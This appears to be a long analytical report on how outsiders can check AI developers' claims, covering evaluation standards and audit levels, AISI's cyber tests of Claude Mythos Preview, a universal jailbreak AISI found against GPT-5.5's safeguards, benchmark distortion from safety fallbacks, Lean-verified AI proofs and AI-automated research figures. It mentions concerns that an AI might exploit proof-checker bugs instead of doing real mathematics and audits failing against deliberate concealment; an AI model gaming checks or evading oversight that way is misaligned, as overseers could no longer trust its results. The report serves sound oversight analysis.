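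Readers often can't check these conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they had. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects and had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret.

### Standards for evaluators and their reports

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, according to the reference in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Version 1 dates from December 2025. It requires technical access sufficient for the particular property under test. As SecureBio, which helped write it, describes the standard, evaluators must also:

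- disclose and minimize conflicts of interest
- control their own methods and analysis
- explain their methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them
- protect sensitive information

People can easily disagree about what counts as "sufficient" access. To make access easier to describe, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, ranging from querying the model with minimal background information to full access to its internals and comprehensive records.

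*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers disclose about their own tests for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria cover why a test is relevant, how it was built and scored, how testers elicited the model's performance, the results with their uncertainty, a comparison with humans, and the developer's conclusions. Developers following the standard also state which results would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before the test.

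Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and found that none gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. The best-reported tests from OpenAI and Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the applicable criteria, and Google's best-reported test met 5. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also omitted expert scores, which would have made the model look more capable and more worrying. When the researchers added them, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

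*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining the whole company. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | Main access | What an audit can catch | What it can miss |
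|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, and some internal information | Abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Some model internals, company documents and staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
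| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

For capability claims, the most useful step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test, while AAL-2 auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, which is a lot for a small evaluator but very little for a company that develops leading models. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

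The people behind these standards have interests of their own. Several contributors to AEF-1 also contributed to the AVERI paper, and many of them work for organizations that carry out evaluations and would gain from more demand for them. The Decoder reported that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and a company that insures AI risks. The standards need the same scrutiny as a developer's claims, though these interests don't make them wrong.

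### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organizations access to help them fix their software.

Withholding a model is sensible if it is as dangerous as its developer claims. But withholding also protects a false claim, because customers can't test it, and it makes the developer look both powerful and responsible. Sam Altman called the approach "fear-based marketing", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had his own interest in making the accusation, but he was right that Anthropic stood to gain from the fear its announcement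 caused.

AISI did have access to Mythos Preview and ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Three complete successes are good evidence that the model could do the task, since it is very unlikely to get through 32 dependent steps by luck. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and with 6 in 10, anywhere from 26% to 88%. The newer version was probably better, but these 20 attempts don't prove it, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time.

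The simulation also couldn't show how the model would do against a company whose security staff were trying to stop it, and it didn't test the claim about thousands of flaws. The makers of the affected software could check each flaw that Anthropic reported to them, but the public couldn't verify the total while most of the details were secret.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon provided strong evidence for the underlying ability. AISI found that it could also complete the 32-step attack, and rated it the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Transformer judged it similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. Altman had accused Anthropic of using this ability as marketing, but his own company had built a model with much the same ability. An analyst who had dismissed the Mythos claim as hype would have been wrong about the ability, though not necessarily about Anthropic's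 motive.

The release of GPT-5.5 also weakened the argument that only a few trusted organizations should have such a model, because OpenAI made a version public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Whether that was wise depends on how well the safeguards worked.

### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

AISI tested those safeguards before release. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

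OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said it had fixed the problem. It also said outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer reports that AISI couldn't properly test that version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account that the released version worked, despite independent evidence that an earlier version had failed.

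This gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was unsafe. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a known weakness, and it also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. However, AISI's name in the release documents could easily lead readers to think AISI had approved the product. An analyst should check exactly which version an outside evaluator tested, and when, before counting the test as support for a later claim.

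### Which model answered? Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can also make it hard to tell which model a tester is measuring. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's more powerful Claude Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, explains that classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead. The apps recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search for it. Through the API, testers got a refusal and could retry with Opus or count the task as a failure.

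That choice barely affected some scores and ruined others. Vals AI, a testing company, scored the model both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

Opus must have correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions in Fable's place. The 93% is roughly what a customer with the fallback would get, so it is the right score for choosing a product. Neither the 93% nor the 56% measures how much science Fable itself knew, and someone who saw only the 94th-place ranking would badly underestimate the model.

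Leaving out the flagged tasks causes a different problem, because the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% for Opus. Across all tasks, including those where Opus stepped in, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Fable was only slightly behind GPT-5.5 in both comparisons, so calling the two about equal is safer than ranking them.

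Anthropic also required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private tests under that condition, because it would have had to give Anthropic the questions. So even a model on sale to the public could go without some of the most trustworthy tests.

Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The public release of a Mythos-class model therefore did little to help ordinary users check Anthropic's claims about hacking, and they still had to rely on evaluators with special access.

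### Promises and audits in December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could in principle see failed test runs as well as successful ones, which would make cherry-picking much harder.

Outside evaluators' contracts will determine how much they can check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these contracts cover access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluators. It warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. It also suggests replacing evaluators regularly, because people who work in a company for a long time may come to share its views.

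Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. Like the September pledges, it shows what the companies say they intend, and it shouldn't change an analyst's view of any particular model.

Illinois has gone further by passing a law. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed, and that giving auditors access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge when a competitor is about to release a better model. But the audits still have to be carried out, and they will help outside analysts only if enough of the findings become public.

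The evaluations done so far are more modest than these plans. AISI, METR, Apollo and SecureBio have tested models and published findings. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated some of the most recent assessments at AAL-1 and acknowledged that work at that level wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

Developers and evaluators have made some progress on the technical obstacles. In a 2026 pilot that MINT Lab describes, Google couldn't see the outside evaluator's test prompts. That arrangement would remove the kind of objection ARC Prize had to testing Fable 5. An earlier trial with Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

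## Can a mathematical or scientific result be checked without trusting the company?

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without any access to the model that wrote it. A valid proof stays valid regardless of how many attempts failed before it or how much money the company stands to make, so most reasons to distrust a benchmark score don't apply. Between September and November 2026, AI companies and their employees claimed progress on four of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. Outsiders confirmed the longest of these proofs in about a day, but they still can't confirm much of what the companies have said about how their models found the proofs.

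### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that ordinary mathematical papers leave for experts to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

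All four of the 2026 claims rely on Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. A large part of the software translates what the author writes into a minimal logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks the translation one step at a time and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

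If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in the file follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to judge whether that is the theorem they care about. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI writes this in Lean as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2". Here p and q can be the same prime, so Lean would accept a very easy, correct proof that leaves the conjecture open.

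Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recommends running some tests before trusting Lean code that an AI wrote. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), led to a checklist of four questions:

- Is the formal statement of the theorem correct?
- Does the code compile without errors?
- Does the code prove that exact statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

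An author can cheat on the third question by marking a gap with the word "sorry", or by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes both tricks.

This question became more pressing in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner hasn't seen one try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof that it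 never accepts a false theorem.

Running a proof through more checkers reduces the risk from bugs in the checkers, but not the risk that the formal statement is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker would accept a given false proof one time in 1,000. If their bugs are independent, three checkers would all accept it only one time in a billion. But if there is a 2% chance that the formal statement is wrong, that chance is still 2% after a hundred checkers have accepted the proof.

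The four questions also don't cover the written paper that usually comes with the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the simple example of an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The conclusion is true, but the factorization is wrong. At x = 0, the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone told only that Lean had verified the proof would think the original argument was sound.

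This happens because the AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that procedure rewards staying close to the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to produce code that Lean accepts. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

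### Four claims from autumn 2026

Three of the four claims concern Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The table shows the status of each claim in early December 2026.

| Claim | What the public has | Who checked it | What they found | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September 8) | Paper and Lean code | Researchers led from Cambridge | The Lean proof differs from the paper | Whether the written proof is correct |
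| Exponential time hypothesis (OpenAI and Anthropic, October 26) | Papers and Lean code from both | Volunteers, and three academics who haven't finished | OpenAI's Lean code proves a weaker bound than its paper states | The academics' verdict |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI, October 26) | Lean code only | Five physicists convened by OpenAI | The Lean statement matches the first half of the problem | The written proof, and the problem's second half |
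| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude, November 20) | Lean code and a four-page note | The Lean and Mathlib communities, and mathematicians at two universities | The statement and the proof are correct | A full proof that people can read |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The newest of these claims has the best support. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

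Mathlib's version is a one-line statement that if zeta(s) is 0, s isn't −2(n + 1) for any whole number n from 0 up, and s isn't 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean gives every function some value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) Any mathematician can compare this line with a textbook, though the definition of zeta behind it takes longer to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in a journal 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so he couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit it.

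Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and that the proof was correct. The nonprofit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file. Volunteers had written the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement. Several proof checkers had then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

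Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib is identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions. One independent checker accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took a little over three.

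Five of the 175,187 files hit a step limit in one checker and passed after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the constructions in the proof. Someone who saw only the runs that hit the limit or gave no verdict might have reported that some checkers had failed to confirm the proof.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that employs Alpöge, but the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The checkers are ordinary programs, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can download the same files and run them again. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

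The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalized version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and Sutherland's checks cover that version too.

No human yet fully understands the proof, and nobody has published a complete readable version in a journal. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. The rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the lack of a decision is no reason to doubt the result.

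On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through it. Experts may need months to check 900 pages of prose, while computers checked 17 million lines in a day.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The official prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. Statements A and B say that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep doing so if no outside force acts on it. C and D say that the motion can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D with a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite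 time.

It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI solved the problem as officially worded. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version with no outside force on the fluid. That version remains open. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that OpenAI had described its Navier-Stokes result on a press call without publishing the proof, so outsiders had nothing to check. A few hours later, OpenAI posted a paper and the Lean code. An analyst who had withheld judgment that morning would have had good reason to change position once outsiders could run the code.

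On October 6, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the code and the paper contain different arguments. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean lemma uses m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the extra one probably doesn't harm the final theorem, but Lean hasn't checked the lemma as the paper states it. The paper and the code also give different formulas for a bound on the fluid's pressure and prove it by different methods.

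The researchers found these mismatches partly by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for them, then checked them by hand. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

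So the mismatch gives little reason to doubt the theorem, but it does justify refereeing the paper like any other. Mathematicians want to reuse the ideas in a proof, and someone could lose months building on a faulty lemma that the Lean code never used.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches, there are 2^n settings to try. The hypothesis says the number of steps must grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n, even for the best algorithm. An algorithm that took 2^(n/100) steps would be an enormous improvement, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis. Refuting it would require the exponent to become an ever smaller fraction of n.

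OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such an algorithm on October 26. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the papers with the Lean code:

| | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Both companies' papers | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean code | 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n) |

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. In both formulas, the exponent divided by n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so either would refute the hypothesis, but this ratio shrinks far more slowly in the second. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the papers' algorithm would beat trying every setting once there were more than 65,536 switches. The bound in OpenAI's Lean code guarantees this only beyond 2^65,536 switches, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the paper gives the sharper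 bound.

Both companies' Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers use a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, a volunteer, reported in November that he had connected the two models, but Claude agents wrote the connecting proof and some of its steps are still in prose. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements by hand but didn't compare them with the papers.

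Anthropic says AI models wrote its Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the paper. Lean's kernel would catch a faulty step whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper means. A second copy of the same model could easily make the same mistake as the first when comparing the two. Anthropic does warn readers that no machine checks this, and it kept the statement short so that people could check it themselves.

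The main human review is unfinished, and the reviewers had issued no report by late November. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis. They took no payment, and they warned in their first public notice that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". Impagliazzo told *Science* that he wasn't 100% certain.

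Some caution is reasonable, since it took 14 months for another mathematician to find a serious error in László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks, though that proof had no Lean version. Novaknown is right that no person has confirmed either ETH proof, but this could mislead readers into thinking that nobody knows anything yet. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow hasn't verified the proof himself, but he thinks it is safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. The two companies' results also support each other to some extent, though it isn't clear how independently they worked.

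### Yang–Mills existence

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object, without approximations, and a proof that it has a "mass gap", which means it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims only the first proof, so a headline saying it had solved the problem would be wrong.

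OpenAI let a committee of five outside physicists decide when to release the proof, and they said they first wanted to be convinced it was correct. Mint reported that they declared themselves satisfied on November 10. They had compared the Lean statement with the problem and published about a million lines of code. Nobody outside has seen the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

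Because the code is public, the result depends mainly on the formal statement, not on the secret document. Mathlib already had a one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis, but for Yang–Mills, people first have to agree on which conditions a theory must satisfy to "exist", and then write them all correctly in Lean. A mistake in the definitions could make the theorem easier than the real problem. Five physicists have looked for such a mistake and are satisfied, which is good evidence, but OpenAI chose them, so mathematicians who had no part in the release should read the definitions too.

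The proof builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called it a "very important milestone" but guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

### Who found the proof, and with how much help?

Lean can verify a theorem but not how it was discovered. Of the six claims a headline can contain, a valid proof establishes only that the system did the task once, perhaps with help.

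By OpenAI's own account, its staff gave the agents working on Navier–Stokes considerable guidance, though they didn't supply the proof. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and assigned more agents to the problem. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

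Alpöge says that he steered the work on the Riemann proof toward a promising approach and that Claude contributed ideas of its own. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics. This makes it more plausible that Claude did much of the hard part, but his account is still one employee's description of his employer's product. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and according to Mint (2026), he had first asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it then.

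It's even harder to check what a result cost. About 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Stan reported that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says the company gave no figure and cites a guess that OpenAI spent about $1 million on computing. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million at retail prices. The two outside estimates don't conflict, because the first is of OpenAI's own expenses and the second is of what it would charge a customer.

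Anthropic says its model refuted the exponential time hypothesis with 14 million tokens and no human input. That is about one nine-thousandth of the tokens OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. The problems are different, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's model is more efficient, and outsiders can't confirm either token count.

The most bitter dispute concerns earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for making fluid equations break down using an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended it with help from AI models, and published their results on the Euler equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of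 OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company's proof. Howlett found the method similar, but Alpöge thought OpenAI's proof looked more like a different Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had.

OpenAI acknowledges that it started after hearing a rumor, which it later traced to the two mathematicians. It says nobody looked at their user data, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Outsiders can compare the published proofs line by line, but only OpenAI can look through its training data. (In 2025 an OpenAI executive had to retract a claim that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, because the solutions were already in the literature.)

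This affects what we can conclude about the model's abilities, but not whether the theorem is true. Finishing a proof with an approach that experts have already found takes a different ability from finding the approach. Finishing the proof is still impressive. Córdoba said he would be very surprised if his own approach had already led to a full solution.

A single proof is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and several others, using about 300 billion tokens in total, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. It announced two major solutions from this effort. However, staff moved agents off the other problems early, so those don't count as ordinary failures.

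Outsiders can't rerun the experiment, because OpenAI used an internal model and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. The best substitute is to look at how many other results the companies produce. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reported in mid-November that the authors had retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Few people had had time to check the rest, though, and nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the Lean code. Even if a fair number of the papers turned out to be wrong, the others would make it very hard to explain the Navier–Stokes result as a lucky accident.

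### Biology has no proof checker

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools.

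Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterward.

Anthropic's scientists hadn't determined what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the preliminary results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", though in Anthropic's press release. Gene editing is still a hypothesis about the pattern, and investors who sold their shares were reacting to that hypothesis.

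To learn what the system does, biologists would have to remove the gene from the virus and see what changes, or purify the enzyme and test what it acts on. Another lab would then have to get the same result. A skeptic can't check the claim by downloading and running a file, because each step takes skilled work and equipment, and the answers can be ambiguous.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same viral signatures and called it "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for his research and shared drafts and analyses with it through his private account.

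If Mestre is right, his complaint is good evidence that the pattern is real, because he had found it separately. It also weakens the claim that the discovery was new and raises questions about how Claude made it. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks his material may have reached the model through its training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment.

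Anthropic said its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, who would know what to ask for and which reports to take seriously. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change in that Claude was given a broad instruction and had to decide for itself what was interesting.

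Repeating the same search now would prove little, since newer models' training data may describe the pattern. An outside evaluator could instead ask a lab for a system that the lab has found but not yet published or discussed with any chatbot. The evaluator would then give Claude a similarly broad instruction and a database that contains the system, and check whether Claude's agents report it.

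## Do claimed gains appear in real work?

Besides single achievements such as proofs, developers claim that AI already does a large share of ordinary work. The most important claims are about AI research, because models that help build better models could speed up progress. In tests so far, agents have handled most of the engineering that AI research requires but have been poor at deciding what to investigate. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra code they write ends up in products that people use.

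### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses an Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, though somebody at Anthropic may still have chosen the task and written the prompt. At AL5, the AI would find the problem itself, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached AL5.

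Claude "collaborates" on most of the remaining work. Anthropic defines this as doing "large chunks of work under close human direction", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, using Slack messages and other internal records. Those records might show that a colleague called a task finished but not how much somebody had to fix later. The percentage also depends on how the company weights its tasks. If Claude leads four tasks that take one hour each and people lead six that take six hours each, Claude leads 40% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours.

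Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026. This is a count, so it depends less on judgment than the 26% figure does. But it measures quantity, so a long routine test file can count for more than a ten-line change that fixes a training run.

Surveying staff isn't a reliable alternative. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing and level of detail of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. An analyst therefore shouldn't dismiss the 26% just because none of the work has reached AL5.

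OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as an AI system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own measurements to conclude that it had met this definition. It measured how often its agents succeeded by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

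In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents were succeeding on their own more often. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is a large gain in seven months, but agents still failed to finish about two thirds of the longer tasks alone. They fit OpenAI's definition of an "intern", which allows for human direction, but they can't be relied on to work unsupervised for three days as a junior colleague might.

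The September rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If the October rates do too, they may be too high or too low. Suppose the classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks, and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. Their true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. An apparent success can also be a failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

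Success also varied widely with the kind of task:

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, it would succeed 52% of the time. If 80% were monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the model. The rate could also fall without the model getting worse, because people may delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI warns about such changes in the mix of tasks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских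 задач* (2026).

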